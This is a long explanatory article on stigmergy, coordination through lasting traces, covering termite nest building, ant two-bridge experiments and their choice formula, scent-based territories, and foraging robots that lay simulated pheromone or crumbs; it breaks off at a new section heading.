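# Coordination through traces: how reactive agents work together without messages, and where this fails

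## Reactive agents, traces and stigmergy

Stigmergy is coordination through the lasting effects of earlier actions. An agent's action changes something in its surroundings, and the change prompts a further action by the same agent or another. The French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé coined the word in 1959 to explain how termites build their nests. Roboticists and computer scientists later took up the idea because it lets very simple agents coordinate without exchanging messages or being present at the same time.

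### Grassé's termites

A termite mound can stand several metres high and hold a network of tunnels and chambers, yet no termite has a blueprint and none directs the others. Theraulaz and Bonabeau's *A Brief History of Stigmergy* describes two opposed explanations that biologists gave for such feats before Grassé. Some treated the colony as a kind of organism. The American entomologist William Morton Wheeler argued for this view in 1911, but he ended up calling the colony an "at present inexplicable emergent level", which left the coordination unexplained. The French biologist Étienne Rabaud held instead that each insect behaves as if it were alone. On his account, a nest built by several wasps is merely the sum of their separate work, and only the observer sees a joint project.

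Grassé watched termites repair a nest. At first they wandered about, dropping mud. Where some of it happened to pile up, other termites added more, until small heaps grew into columns and the columns met in arches. He concluded, in the translation given in Holland and Melhuish's *Introduction to stigmergy*, "The worker does not direct his work, but is guided by it." He formed the name stigmergy from the Greek *stigma*, a goad or sting, and *ergon*, work. Rabaud was right that a termite follows its own reflexes and takes little notice of its nestmates, but he missed that each termite's mud changes what the next one senses, which is enough to coordinate their work.

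A single animal can coordinate with itself in the same way. The solitary mud wasp *Paralastor* builds a funnel over the entrance to its nest hole in five stages, and the sight of each completed stage triggers the next. In 1978 an experimenter named Smith made a round hole in the neck of a funnel just after the wasp had finished the third stage. The wasp examined the damage several times and then started a second funnel over the hole, on top of the first. A round hole is the wasp's cue to start a funnel, and it had no other information to act on. Roboticists call this perceptual aliasing, where two situations that require different actions look the same to the agent.

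Because a wasp cannot tell its own work from another's, it can take over a half-finished nest at any stage. Holland and Melhuish contrast this with the digger wasp, in which one movement sets an internal state that helps to start the next. Unlike that internal state, a cue in the mud is available to any insect that comes by.

According to Heylighen (2016), in *Stigmergy as a Universal Coordination Mechanism I*, stigmergy was little known outside a small circle of insect specialists until about 1990. One of them, Jean-Louis Deneubourg, also belonged to the Brussels group around the chemist Ilya Prigogine, which studied complex systems and saw stigmergy as a prime example of spontaneous order. Computer scientists then began to simulate colonies as swarms of simple agents, and they based algorithms on ant trails to solve problems such as finding a travelling salesman's shortest tour.

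### What makes an agent reactive

A reactive agent acts by applying a rule to what it senses now, without consulting a model of the world. The idea comes from the behaviour-based robotics of the mid-1980s, which Rodney Brooks at MIT did much to start. Earlier robots had mostly built an internal description of their surroundings and used it to plan before moving. Brooks and others connected sensing directly to movement through layers of simple routines. The lecture slides for *An Introduction to Multiagent Systems* make the same distinction between deliberative components, which hold a symbolic world model and make plans, and reactive ones, which respond to events without complex reasoning. According to the slides, many researchers think neither approach is enough alone and build hybrids.

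In its purest form, a reactive agent is a lookup table. Theraulaz and Bonabeau describe simulated wasps that move at random through a lattice and sense the twenty cells around them, each of which is empty or holds one of two types of brick. That allows 3²⁰ local arrangements, about 3.5 billion. A wasp lays a brick only when the arrangement matches an entry in its table. Tables of 12 to 39 entries were enough to build structures that resemble the nests of real wasp species.

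Strictly, a reactive agent has no memory. Nolfi (2002), in *Power and Limits of Reactive Agents*, showed that agents without any internal state can solve relatively complex tasks. But he also argued that many intermediate cases lie between pure reaction and full representation, including agents whose internal states record what they did earlier. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Tracking Information Flow through the Environment*, give a convenient way to measure an agent's memory. Their controller takes the current percept and internal state, and returns an action and the next internal state. With one state it is a lookup table. With *N* states it can hold at most log₂ *N* bits, so two states are enough to record whether the agent is carrying something, and the largest controllers they evolved, which have thirteen states, can hold at most about 3.7 bits.

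The literature has no agreed limit on how much internal state a reactive agent can have. Here, an agent with a few states that mark a phase of work or a recent event still counts as reactive, because those states don't let it work out what lies beyond its senses. An agent that stores a map or compares plans before it acts is not reactive.

Most multi-agent AI of the 1990s used deliberating agents. These were software programs, usually of several different designs, that had stored knowledge and explicitly assigned tasks and communicated in symbols. Ants in a colony, by contrast, are mostly alike and have bodies, nobody assigns them tasks, and they use no symbols. In *Expert Assessment of Human-Human Stigmergy*, a report for the Canadian defence research agency, Parunak (2005) sees a trade-off between the two kinds of agent. Deliberating agents have to represent the behaviour wanted of the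 whole system explicitly, which suits a well-known environment. Reactive agents can produce behaviour that no one specified, which suits exploration, though he concedes that the result may be pathological, as in herding.

### Agent, medium, trace and rule

Heylighen (2015), *Stigmergy as a Universal Coordination Mechanism*, gives the most general account of stigmergy. Its abstract lists five components: action, agent, medium, trace and coordination. Later authors usually work with four. Paredes García (2026), in *Ledger-State Stigmergy*, gives them as the agent that acts, the medium in which traces persist, the trace that an action leaves, and the rule that links a trace to a later action. *Stigmergic Independent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2019) lists medium, trace, condition and action, which splits the rule in two and leaves the agent implicit. The lists divide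 the same process differently. In Grassé's case, the termite is the agent, the soil of the nest is the medium, the dropped mud is the trace, and "add mud where mud has piled up" is the rule.

A formal version makes plain what the rule may depend on. In Paredes García's *Axiomatic shared-medium coordination for stigmergic systems* (2026) the medium is in some state *m*. Agent *i* observes a part or aspect of it, O_i(*m*), and responds with R_i(O_i(*m*)), which may be inaction. An action *a* turns the medium into U(*m*, *a*), and between steps the medium may also change by itself, through a decay operator D:

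*m*′ = D(U(*m*, *a*))

If D changes nothing, a trace stays until an agent alters it, as mud does. If D weakens traces, they fade over time, as scent does when it evaporates. No term represents anything passed directly between agents. The response R_i takes the observation as its only argument, so these agents are strictly reactive and have no memory. The formalism gives each observation exactly one response, while real insects respond with a certain probability.

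Holland and Melhuish point out that a change to the medium must also last long enough to affect later behaviour, which effectively rules out stigmergy in empty or fast-changing surroundings such as air and open water.

### Kinds of trace

A marker trace, such as an ant's scent trail, does no work itself and matters only because agents sense it. A half-built wall or a mown strip of grass is a work trace because it is part of the job. Researchers call work traces "sematectonic", a word the biologist E. O. Wilson coined from the Greek for "sign" and "builder".

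Whichever it is, an agent may respond to how much of the trace there is or to what kind it is. Theraulaz and Bonabeau call the former quantitative stigmergy: the stimuli differ only in strength, and a stronger one makes the response more likely. In qualitative stigmergy the stimuli differ in type, and different types set off different actions. (Later writers, Paredes García among them, sometimes credit the two with the marker and work distinction as well, but their article does not draw it.)

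The two distinctions are independent, and Parunak gives an insect example for each of the four combinations. An ant that climbs the gradient of a single pheromone responds to the strength of a marker trace. Most insect species have a few dozen pheromones, and an ant whose choice depends on which combination of them is present responds to the kind of marker. Some ants gather their dead into cemeteries and choose where to drop a corpse by the density of corpses already there, so they respond to the quantity of a work trace. A paper wasp adding a cell to its comb responds to the shape of a work trace, since it is about ten times more likely to build at a site that already has three walls than at a site with two.

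Real cases do not always fit one of the four types. Termite pellets contain pheromone, so Grassé's own example mixes marker and work. Holland and Melhuish use "qualitative" slightly differently, for any trace that changes which action the agent chooses. They note that a trace that varies only in strength can cause such a change when it crosses a threshold. Heylighen's *Stigmergy as a Universal Coordination Mechanism II* (2016) treats all such distinctions as matters of degree.

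### Coordination, cooperation and communication

Coordination means that actions fit together, whether or not anyone intends it. Cooperation is joint action for mutual benefit, and in the harder cases each party would do better by leaving the effort to the others. The two are easy to confuse in termites, because members of a colony have largely the same interests. *Ledger-State Stigmergy* describes a case of coordination without cooperation. On a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly, a contract can offer a task and display a flag that reads "open". Any program that detects the flag may claim the task. Several often try at once, one succeeds, and the others lose the fee they paid. The flag coordinates the programs well enough that only one gets the task, but they are rivals throughout.

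*Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* includes cooperation in its definition of stigmergy, which it calls "indirect, environment-mediated cooperation". The argument is that agents will meet resistance when their changes to the medium hinder others, while changes that happen to help others will be reinforced, so that over time the mutually useful changes survive. This may well happen, but it requires the harmed agent to notice the harm and be able to undo it, and the mechanism of stigmergy includes neither ability.

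The phrase "without communication" needs even more care. Heylighen writes in a 2015 abstract that stigmergy needs no communication, but in his 2016 account of termites that their only communication is indirect. A. Vasuki's 2020 textbook (Taylor & Francis) calls stigmergy "a non-symbolic form of local communication". These statements are compatible if we separate the senses of "communication". A message is information that an agent sends to others on purpose, through a channel meant for it, like a radio packet or a spoken instruction. A signal is a sign that goes with something in the present situation, like an alarm call when a hawk is overhead. A symbol is a conventional sign that can stand for something absent, future or imagined, like the word "hawk" when no hawk is present.

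An ant that lays scent on its way back from food sends no message, because it addresses nobody; Klyubin and colleagues include the lack of a specific recipient in their description of stigmergy. The scent is still a signal, because it accompanies food that is there now or was until recently. It is not a symbol, because an ant cannot lay a trail to food that the colony will need next month. An ant trail is therefore communication only if signals count as communication. A cemetery heap is not even a signal, because the corpses stand for nothing but themselves. When an experimenter reports that robots or simulated animals coordinated "without communication", this may mean without messages, without signals or without symbols, and these claims differ greatly in strength.

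### Cases at the edge

A footprint is a trace because it lasts and others can sense it, but one footprint that prompts no action is not yet stigmergy. Parunak describes how footprints become stigmergy when people cross a lawn. They kill the grass they tread on, later walkers prefer the smoother ground, and a path forms that nobody planned. The grass grows back if people stop using the path. Holland and Melhuish imagine a driver on a muddy track who steers one way while deep ruts carry the car another way. They call this passive stigmergy, because earlier drivers have changed the outcome of the action without changing the driver's choice. It falls outside the usual definition, in which a trace stimulates an action. A hunter who follows an animal's tracks also falls outside, because although the tracks prompt the pursuit, the animal's walk and the hunter's pursuit do not form a coordinated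 whole. Counting this as stigmergy would extend the word to every use of evidence.

Klyubin and colleagues take their example of the pilot's marker from an earlier study of airline crews. Long before landing, one pilot calculates the flap settings for various speeds and sets markers on the airspeed indicator. During the landing, the crew compare the needle with the markers instead of repeating the calculation. This is a marker trace in a medium, and the pilot who set it may be among those who later respond to it. It is also a message, because the pilot places it on purpose, on an instrument with markers made for that use, for a crew who know what it means. Ants and termites are special because their traces work without being meant as messages.

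Flocking birds also coordinate, but each aligns its flight directly with that of its neighbours, in real time. Heylighen's essay *Stigmergy* contrasts flocking with stigmergy because the birds do not coordinate through a trace. *On the Role of Stigmergy in Cognition* (Correia, Sebastião and Santana, 2017) also excludes direct interaction from stigmergy. Others define stigmergy more broadly. Parunak counts wolves that surround their prey as stigmergic, although each wolf simply moves towards the prey and away from the other wolves. Theraulaz and Bonabeau include the spatial distribution of a colony's members among the ways in which the colony stores a record of its activity.

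A good test for stigmergy is to remove an agent and see whether anything remains for the next one to respond to. Klyubin and colleagues did this in a simulation where one agent pushed a box around a grid and was then replaced by another, so that only the box's position could link the two. By this test, bird flocks and wolves encircling prey are not examples of stigmergy, because each animal's contribution disappears when it is removed.

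Editing an encyclopedia page is a clear case of stigmergy. A reader of Wikipedia notices an error and corrects it, and the changed page prompts the next reader to correct something else, without any contact between them. The page is a work trace, and the stigmergy is qualitative because editors respond mostly to the page's content. Editors remember, plan and know what an encyclopedia is for, so stigmergy does not require reactive agents, although reactive agents depend on it more. *Social Cognition, Artefacts, and Stigmergy Revisited* (2016) notes that some researchers use the term "cognitive stigmergy" when the agents can think. The traces here also consist of words, so an editor who cannot repair a sentence can attach a note asking for a source, possibly one that nobody has found yet.

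## Scent trails and scent marks

An ant trail is a marker trace whose scent evaporates unless other ants renew it, so its strength depends on how many ants have passed and how recently. Ants turn towards the scent of their nestmates, which gathers the colony on a few routes. Foxes and many other mammals also leave scent marks that fade, but they turn back from the marks of strangers, which spreads them out over the land.

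### The two-bridge experiments

Around 1990 Deneubourg, Simon Goss and their colleagues tested how well scent alone could guide a colony. They used Argentine ants (*Linepithema humile*), which lay scent both on the way to food and on the way back. A bridge joined the nest to a food source and split partway along into two branches that later rejoined.

In the simplest version, the branches had the same length. The ants first used both in similar numbers, but the colony eventually settled on one. Neither branch was better, so the choice must have been due to chance. A few more ants happened to take one branch early on, their extra scent attracted others, and those ants added more scent.

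Goss then made one branch twice as long as the other. *Inspiration for optimization from social insect behaviour* (Bonabeau, Dorigo and Theraulaz, 2000) reports 14 runs with both branches open from the start, and in most of them the colony chose the short branch. No ant has to compare the branches. The first ants find no scent at the fork and split about evenly. Those on the short branch reach the food while the others are still on their way. The short branch already carries their scent, so they tend to return by it. They also reach the nest first, so the next ants to set out find more scent on the short side.

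In 18 further runs, the experimenters opened the short branch 30 minutes after the long one. The colony kept using the long branch, although it was twice as long.

Colonies of another species, *Lasius niger*, also pick the shorter of two paths, but they do it differently. Beckers, Deneubourg and Goss (1992) found that ants making U-turns on the path contributed much more to the choice than the marking of the path in both directions. So we can't infer which rule ants follow just from their colony finding the shorter path.

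### The choice rule

Deneubourg summed up the ants' behaviour at a fork in one formula. Let *A* and *B* be the amounts of scent on the two branches, counted as the number of ants that have marked each. The probability that the next ant takes branch A is

P(A) = (k + A)^h / ((k + A)^h + (k + B)^h)

The constant *k* works as a threshold, and the ants choose almost at random while *A* and *B* are small compared with it. The exponent *h* sets how strongly they respond to a difference between *A* and *B*. *Individual rules for trail pattern formation in Argentine ants (Linepithema humile)* (Perna, Granovskiy and colleagues, 2012) reports that an exponent of about 2 fits the two-bridge results for both species, while an experiment with ants in a corridor gave 4.

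If *k* = 20 and there are 30 marks on branch A and 10 on branch B, the share of the next ants that choose branch A is 50² / (50² + 30²), or about 0.74, for *h* = 2, and 50 / 80, or about 0.63, for *h* = 1. Both are below branch A's 75% share of the scent, so its lead will shrink. With ten times as much scent, 300 marks and 100, branch A attracts 73% of the ants for *h* = 1, which is still less than its share. For *h* = 2 it attracts 88%, so its lead grows.

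To see where this ends, we need the equation for evaporation. If a fraction ρ of the scent disappears in each time step and *q* new marks arrive, then

A(t + 1) = (1 − ρ) · A(t) + q

The amount of scent A stops changing when the loss ρA equals the gain q, which happens at A = q/ρ. If every minute a tenth of the scent disappears and five ants leave one mark each, the trail levels off at 50 marks. If the ants then stop coming, about 17 marks remain after ten minutes and 5 after twenty-two.

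In a steady state with two branches, the ants must divide in the same proportion as the scent, which means that A/B = ((k + A)/(k + B))^h. With *h* = 1 the only solution is A = B, so the colony drifts back to an even split whatever happened earlier. With *h* = 2 the equation reduces to

(A − B)(k² − AB) = 0

so there is a second possibility, AB = k². The total amount of scent, *q*/ρ for the whole bridge, determines whether the colony can reach it. For *k* = 20 it needs more than 40 marks in all. At 50 marks, the colony settles with 40 on one branch and 10 on the other. At 100 the split is about 96 to 4, and at 400 it is about 399 to 1. Above 40 marks the even split is also unstable. If chance turns a split of 50 and 50 into 51 and 49, the next ant takes the stronger branch with probability 0.514, which is more than its 51% of the scent, and the small lead grows.

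To choose a branch, a colony therefore needs both the steep rule and enough traffic to keep the scent above the threshold. With these numbers, a colony whose marks last ten minutes on average must send more than four ants a minute over the bridge, or it will keep using both branches.

Von Thienen notes that simulations based on the formula could not fully reproduce the shortest-path experiments, even with its parameters freely adjusted to fit. Deneubourg's group fitted the formula to the behaviour of whole colonies, so it may not describe what any single ant does.

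Perna and colleagues filmed Argentine ants exploring an empty arena to study how individuals respond to scent. They estimated the scent at each point from the number of ants that had already walked there. An ant's speed did not depend on the scent, but its average turn was proportional to (L − R)/(L + R), where *L* and *R* are the amounts of scent within a centimetre to its front left and front right. The turn therefore depends on the difference in scent relative to the total, which is Weber's law and also describes much of human perception. By this measure the ants respond in simple proportion, as with *h* = 1, which should prevent a colony from settling on a branch.

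They resolved the puzzle by following an ant's path up to the fork. The ant takes many small steps, each with a slight bias towards the stronger scent and a random error. The biases add up in proportion to the number of steps, while the errors partly cancel and grow only with the square root of that number. By the time the ant reaches the fork, its weak preference at each step has become a strong preference for one branch. In a simulation with this rule, about 70% of the ants ended up on one of two branches. Real colonies often favour one branch more strongly, though the simulated share depended on the size of the bridge and on how much the ants' direction varied. The steep formula can therefore still describe the colony even if individual ants do not follow it.

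The evaporation equation is also a simplification. Poissonnier, Amichot and colleagues (2026), in *Imaging the building blocks of ant pheromone communication*, made the first direct measurements of single scent deposits, left by *Lasius niger* ants walking over a glass bridge. A fresh droplet loses most of its volume within seconds, probably because a solvent evaporates, and leaves a thin solid patch. About a tenth of the patch disappears with a time constant of 63 minutes, and the rest is still there a day later. That tenth is probably the scent that ants follow, and it fades much as the equation assumes. Earlier work found that ants follow a trail on glass for up to 45 minutes, when about half of this scent should still be left. If so, a trail stops working when it becomes too faint to detect, well before the scent is gone.

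The deposits also varied more than twentyfold in volume, from under 0.2 picolitres to over 4. About 90% of the variance was between ants, although only five ants were sampled. Once, an ant bent its abdomen to the ground as if to mark but left nothing the microscope could detect. Deneubourg's rule gives every ant's mark the same weight. If a few ants lay most of the scent, the early lead that decides between two equal branches may depend on which ants come first.

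### Robots that follow scent

Robots have no scent glands, so engineers must find substitutes for scent. Adams (2021), in *A Stigmergy-Based Design for a Minimalistic Foraging Robotic Swarm*, sorts these into three groups. Some are physical marks such as chemicals, heat or glowing paint, which Adams considers too complex for practical use. Others use a computer or a prepared floor to simulate the scent, which suits the laboratory but requires central control. In the third group, some robots stop and act as beacons, each storing a scent value for its surroundings. Adams prefers beacons for use outside the laboratory, though they can't do other work while they stand still, and they get in the way.

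Talamali, Bose and colleagues (2020), in *Sophisticated collective foraging with minimalist agents*, took the second approach with Kilobots, small robots that move at about one centimetre a second. Overhead cameras tracked the robots while a computer updated a grid of simulated scent twice a second. Evaporation halved each mark in about ten seconds. A robot sensed only whether scent was present in each of four sectors in front of it, not how much there was. It wandered at random until it found a source, then picked up a virtual item and headed home, dropping scent on the way. The robots always knew the direction of home, so a robot that found a trail could follow it away from home.

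In a simulated version of the two-bridge experiment, 50 such robots could take a path of 1.4 metres or one of 1.8 metres. Over 100 runs they almost always used the shorter path, and when the experimenters blocked it, they used the longer one. The robots could not compare two strengths of scent, so Deneubourg's rule could not have guided them. Talamali and colleagues attribute the result to the way the robots' movements interacted with the fading of the scent. They expect ants, which can sense differences in strength, to find the shortest path in a wider range of conditions.

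The experimenters gave 50 real robots a choice between a rich source one metre from home and a poorer one 60 centimetres from home. They ran three one-hour tests in each of two settings. In the first, a robot marked its path home much more often after visiting the rich source, and the swarm favoured that source. In the second, a robot marked its path regardless of the source's quality and tended to abandon sources that took long to reach, and the swarm favoured the nearer source. The real robots collected less than the simulated ones because they slowed as their batteries ran down, but they made the same choices. The experimenters also ran three tests with 200 real robots.

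These robots always used scent, so the tests can't show how much it helped. Hecker, Letendre and colleagues compared shared scent with private memory in *Formica ex Machina*. One robot or a team of three searched a concrete circle, three metres in radius, for 32 electronic tags. With private memory, a robot that had found a tag could return there later. Three robots using memory alone collected tags about twice as fast as one robot.

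To share scent, a robot that found several tags close together reported the place to a central server, which gave the place a scent value that faded with time. When a robot came home, the server picked one of the places still on its list and sent the robot there. In simulation, teams of three that also used this scent did 10% to 50% better than teams with memory alone, depending on how the tags were arranged. With real robots the researchers saw no improvement, though their abstract is more positive. They ran only three such trials, all with one layout, but they mainly blame navigation errors. A lost robot reported a wrong place and the server sent other robots there, whereas a mistake in private memory misleads only the robot that made it.

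Hecker's scent is also a borderline trace. A robot deliberately sends a location by radio, which is a message, and only the fading list on the server works like a trail. The location can be wrong if the robot has misjudged its position, whereas an ant that loses its way still lays its scent where it walked.

### Marks that keep others away

Marking and fading can also keep animals apart. *Animal Interactions and the Emergence of Territoriality* (Giuggioli, Potts and Harris, 2011) uses a simple model to show how territories can form without any animal knowing where its borders lie. In the model, several animals step at random between neighbouring squares of a grid, marking each square they visit. An animal that finds another's fresh mark retreats to a square without foreign scent. Marks lose their effect after a fixed time.

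Each animal marks the ground around it with scent, which keeps the others out. Borders form where two marked areas meet. Although the grid is uniform, the territories differ in size, with small ones squeezed between large ones and gaps that hardly any animal visits. Field biologists see the same features in real animals' territories and often attribute them to where the food is.

How firm the borders are depends on how long a mark lasts. *Large deviations of a random walk model with emerging territories* (2020) describes the two extremes. If marks have a lifetime of zero, the animals ignore one another and wander independently. If marks last as long as the whole simulation, the territories never move. In between, a stretch of border shifts when the scent expires before its owner returns and a neighbour gets there first. The important quantity is therefore the ratio of a mark's lifetime to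 the time an animal needs to cross its territory and come back. A larger territory takes longer to cross, so the lifetime of the scent limits how much land one animal can hold.

Giuggioli and colleagues tested the model on foxes in Bristol. They used the foxes' recorded movements to calculate how long a scent mark should stay active. They compared the result with observations from a mange epidemic in the mid-1990s, when neighbours took three to four days to move into a territory after all its residents had died. A one-dimensional version of the model gave a lifetime that agreed well with this delay. The more realistic two-dimensional version agreed only after the researchers assumed that foxes spend extra time marking along their borders. Foxes do tend to linger there, but the adjustment makes the match weaker evidence for the model.

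Engineers use repulsion to make robots search or clean a whole floor. In the 1990s Israel Wagner, Michael Lindenbaum and Alfred Bruckstein worked out how robots that leave evaporating scent can do this without a map. Their method divides the floor into tiles. A robot marks the tile it is on, senses the scent on the neighbouring tiles and moves to the one with the weakest scent, which robots visited longest ago.

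If the floor is connected, no tile stays unvisited. Suppose robots keep returning to a tile with four neighbours, one of which they have never entered. Each departing robot picks the neighbour with the oldest mark, or with none, so within four departures one must enter the neglected tile. The same argument then applies to that tile's neighbours, and so on across the floor. It still holds if some of the robots break down. Fading acts as a clock, since a robot can judge from a mark's weakness how long ago the last visit was.

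Robots with marker pens, which Talamali and colleagues mention in their review, also covered an area better than robots without them, although ink does not fade. If every mark stays equally dark, a robot can tell visited ground from new ground but not an old visit from a recent one. That is enough for covering the floor once, but not for a patrol that must keep returning.

### Getting stuck on an old trail

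The two-bridge experiments also showed the best-known failure of scent trails. When the short branch opened after 30 minutes, the long branch had all the scent, so most ants kept using it. If the long branch held 400 marks, then with *k* = 20 and *h* = 2, only about one ant in 440 would choose the short branch. Evaporation does not solve this, because ants on the long branch renew its scent as fast as it fades. The trail can last as long as they keep using it.

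A simulation by Vellinger, Antonic and Tuci (2025), in *From Pheromones to Policies*, shows how common this can be. The simulated nematode worms chose among three places according to the food there and the scent left by earlier worms. After 100 rounds the food moved from one place to another, but the swarm gathered at the new place in only 13 of 100 runs. The scent at the old place still drew worms there, and they added more.

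Several repairs exist, and each has a cost that follows from the choice rule.

The simplest is to make the ants choose more randomly. Raising *k* from 20 to 100 makes them less sensitive to scent, so an unmarked branch competing with one that has 400 marks attracts one ant in 26 instead of one in 440. This gives a better branch more chances to build up scent. But the colony then needs more than 200 marks before it can settle on a branch, and even with 400, about one ant in fifteen still takes the rejected branch.

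Vellinger and colleagues confined the randomness to a minority of worms, which ignored scent altogether. The swarm could then switch to the new place after the food moved. The worms that ignore scent waste effort while the old trail still leads to food, so the right number of them depends on how often the food moves.

Real ants may have explorers of this kind because they can navigate by more than scent. *Extinction and Metastability of Pheromone-Roads in Stochastic Models for Foraging Walks* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers laid an angled trail of extracted scent that led homeward in one direction, while the ants could see that the nest lay in another. The paper calls ants that go home by sight instead of following the scent "pioneering ants". *Messaging strategies and the emergence of echo chambers in collective decision-making* (2026) models a similar conflict. Food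 switches between two trails, and each ant weighs its own noisy impression of where the food is now against the scent others have left.

Another repair is faster evaporation, which computer scientists use in ant colony optimization, a family of algorithms that search for short tours with simulated trails. In the simplest version that Bonabeau and colleagues describe, half of the scent on every link between two cities typically disappears after each round, and the simulated ants then add new scent, more for shorter tours. Evaporation this fast is far from biologically plausible, and the trails of Argentine ants last too long for such flexibility. The algorithm also leaves a little scent on every link, so that the ants can quickly reinforce an alternative when a link fails.

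As marks evaporate, the group loses its memory. In the two-branch example, a tenfold increase in ρ cuts 400 marks to 40, the point at which the colony can no longer settle on either branch. A trail to distant food disappears if the marks fade before enough ants have made the round trip. No single rate suits every situation, and Poissonnier and colleagues cite work in which algorithms that adjust their own evaporation rate did better on changing problems than algorithms with a fixed rate.

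A group can also mark what to avoid. Pharaoh's ants (*Monomorium pharaonis*) put a repellent scent on unrewarding trails, so ants can avoid a trail before its old scent fades. *Adaptive Repulsive Pheromone Clustering for Foraging Robot Swarms* (Pena-Caballero, Tarawneh and Lu, 2026) tests a similar idea with 16 simulated robots collecting scattered items. The robots recorded where they had searched and reported those places on returning to the nest. A program there grouped the places into regions and sent robots with no better lead to search outside them.

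They compared this with an earlier method that sent robots to the least visited squares of a coarse grid, and ran each setup 50 times. The repellent marks cut the time for the last tenth of the items, which is the hardest to find, by 13% when the items lay in clusters and by 22% when they were spread at random. But when the items lay in a mixture of large piles, small piles and single pieces, the new method took 32% longer. This is probably because a robot can search a region and miss a single item there, and the nest then steers later robots away from that region. The regions in this system do not fade, so a wrongly marked region stays marked.

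Some ants avoid this problem by leading nestmates to food in person as well as using scent. According to Talamali and colleagues, this lets *Tetramorium caespitum* switch to a richer food source when one becomes available, while *Lasius niger*, which recruits only by scent, stays with the poorer one.

### Mills and crowds

If a group of army ants loses contact with the main column, its members may begin to follow one another's trails in a closed circle, known as an ant mill. A mill can go on until the ants die of exhaustion. The naturalist William Beebe described one in 1921 that was about 370 metres round, and each ant took two and a half hours to complete a lap.

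Every ant in a mill follows the ordinary trail rule correctly. A stretch of the circle smells the same as a stretch of a trail that leads somewhere, so the ants have no cue to stop. This is perceptual aliasing again, as with the wasp and its funnel, and it affects the whole group at once. The ants renew the scent before it evaporates, so the circle persists. If they used permanent marks, such as pebbles, the circle would remain even after they died. The ants escape if enough of them stray and happen to find another trail, so randomness helps here too. The trail rule also doesn't depend on who laid the scent or why, so forged marks can mislead the ants that follow it.

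Scent can also attract more agents than a route can carry. Talamali and colleagues calculated how a swarm should divide itself between two sources to bring home as much as possible, and compared the result with simulated swarms of 50 to 500 robots. The swarms of 200 did best. With 500 robots, the best plan would have been to keep most robots off the better path so that those on it could move freely. Instead, the robots split evenly between the two sources and blocked each other on both paths. When the researchers let robots pass through one another, some of the swarms came close to the best division.

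Talamali and colleagues had tried to prevent congestion by letting a robot abandon a source if the trip home took too long, as it does on a crowded path. This was not enough with 500 robots. A robot can tell from a trail that many others have used a path, but not how many are on it now, and these robots could not sense one another. The team suggests giving them that ability.

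## Pebbles, crumbs and building material

A scent trail weakens by itself, but a crumb, a number on the floor or a lump of mud stays until an agent moves or changes it. To get rid of an old trace of this kind, the agents have to remove it themselves. Some of these objects are marker traces, such as crumbs that lead to a find, and others are the material the agents work with, such as bricks.

### Robots that drop crumbs

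The best-known design of this kind is for collecting rocks on another planet. In *Cooperation Between Distributed Agents Through Self-Organisation* (1990), Steels imagined a vehicle that lands on unmapped ground and sends out small robots to fetch samples of a rare rock that usually lies in clusters. He considered the deliberating agents common at the time unrealistic for this job, because each robot would have needed a computer as powerful as a large workstation, and no program could yet turn sensor readings into the descriptions that such reasoning requires. He instead started with simulated robots that could do very little and added one ability at a time.

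The first robots wandered at random, picked up any sample they came across and dropped it when they reached the vehicle. Eight of them needed about 30,000 steps to bring in 100 samples. Adding robots shortened the search for samples but not the return trip, because each loaded robot still had to find the vehicle by wandering on its own.

Steels then had the vehicle emit a sound that grew weaker with distance. A loaded robot could now go straight home by moving towards the louder sound. An empty robot moved away from the vehicle until it could no longer detect the sound and then turned back, so the team swept the surrounding area in waves. However, a robot that had found a cluster could not help the others find it.

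Crumbs solved that. With them, eight robots needed about 2,500 steps for the whole job, a twelfth of the time that random search had taken, and 256 robots needed slightly under 1,000. Payne (2016), in *Behaviour Based Robots*, a set of lecture slides, gives the design as a list of rules in order of priority. At each step a robot carries out the first rule whose condition holds:

1. If there is an obstacle, change direction.
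2. If carrying a sample at the base, drop the sample.
3. If carrying a sample elsewhere, drop two crumbs and move towards the base.
4. If there is a sample, pick it up.
5. If there are crumbs, pick up one and move away from the base.
6. Otherwise, move at random.

We can run these rules by hand on a strip of ground with the base at position 0 and three samples at position 5. A single robot has just found the samples. It picks one up and drops two crumbs at each position on the way home. If its first random step from the base takes it back to position 1, it follows the crumbs out, removing one at each position. At position 5 it picks up the next sample instead of a crumb, because rule 4 comes before rule 5.

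| Crumbs at position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first load | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| After walking out again | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| After the second load | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| After the third load | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| After four more visits, with no samples left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Each successful round trip adds a crumb to every position along the trail, and each fruitless one takes a crumb away. Only loaded robots lay crumbs, so once a source is exhausted, the robots that follow its trail gradually remove it. Argentine ants also lay scent on the way out, which is one reason their trails can remain after they stop being useful. But crumbs that no robot finds stay for ever, like the last two at position 5, whereas unused scent fades.

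A new trail is easily erased when there are many robots. If three empty robots set out along a trail two crumbs deep before anyone returns with a load, the first two remove it and the third finds no trail. In Steels's simulation, many robots similarly followed the first trail outwards and wore much of it away, but the loaded robots restored it on their way back.

In Steels's own version of rule 5, an empty robot moves towards the highest concentration of crumbs instead of away from the base. Steels noted with surprise that the robots still mostly went the right way. They did so because more crumbs lie near the samples, as at position 5 in the table, and because most robots have just come from the vehicle and so join the trail at its home end. Once the trail existed, the design worked almost as well as it could. In one run with 16 robots, from about the 17th sample onwards, the robots reached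 nearly every sample in just the time it took to walk there, and most of the wasted time was spent finding the first one.

### Chains of robots

Alexis Drogoul and Jacques Ferber took up Steels's problem in *From Tom Thumb to the Dockers* (1992). Tom Thumb is the boy in the French tale who drops pebbles, and later crumbs, to find his way home. The dockers are robots that hand samples to one another. When an empty robot meets a loaded one, it takes the sample and carries it towards the base, while the other goes back for more. The robots then form a chain along the route, each covering a short stretch, and no longer have to squeeze past one another.

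*Interactive Surface for Bio-inspired Robotics, Re-examining Foraging Models* describes a test of Drogoul and Ferber's model with real robots. The robots moved over a computer-driven surface where they could read and write marks, and the surface made the marks spread and evaporate. Chains of robots emerged in this test too.

Robots can also form a chain themselves, taking the place of the crumbs. Goss and Deneubourg designed robots that stand in a line, each emitting a signal that shows its position in the chain. According to the SWARM-BOTS project, whose robots formed chains linked by sight, a robot that tracks its position by measuring its own movements accumulates errors, and a purely reactive robot can get lost on open ground and cannot travel between distant places. A chain gives the robot something to follow, but the robots in the chain are not free to search or carry. The chain is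 not a trace, because it disappears with the robots that form it.

### Numbers on the floor

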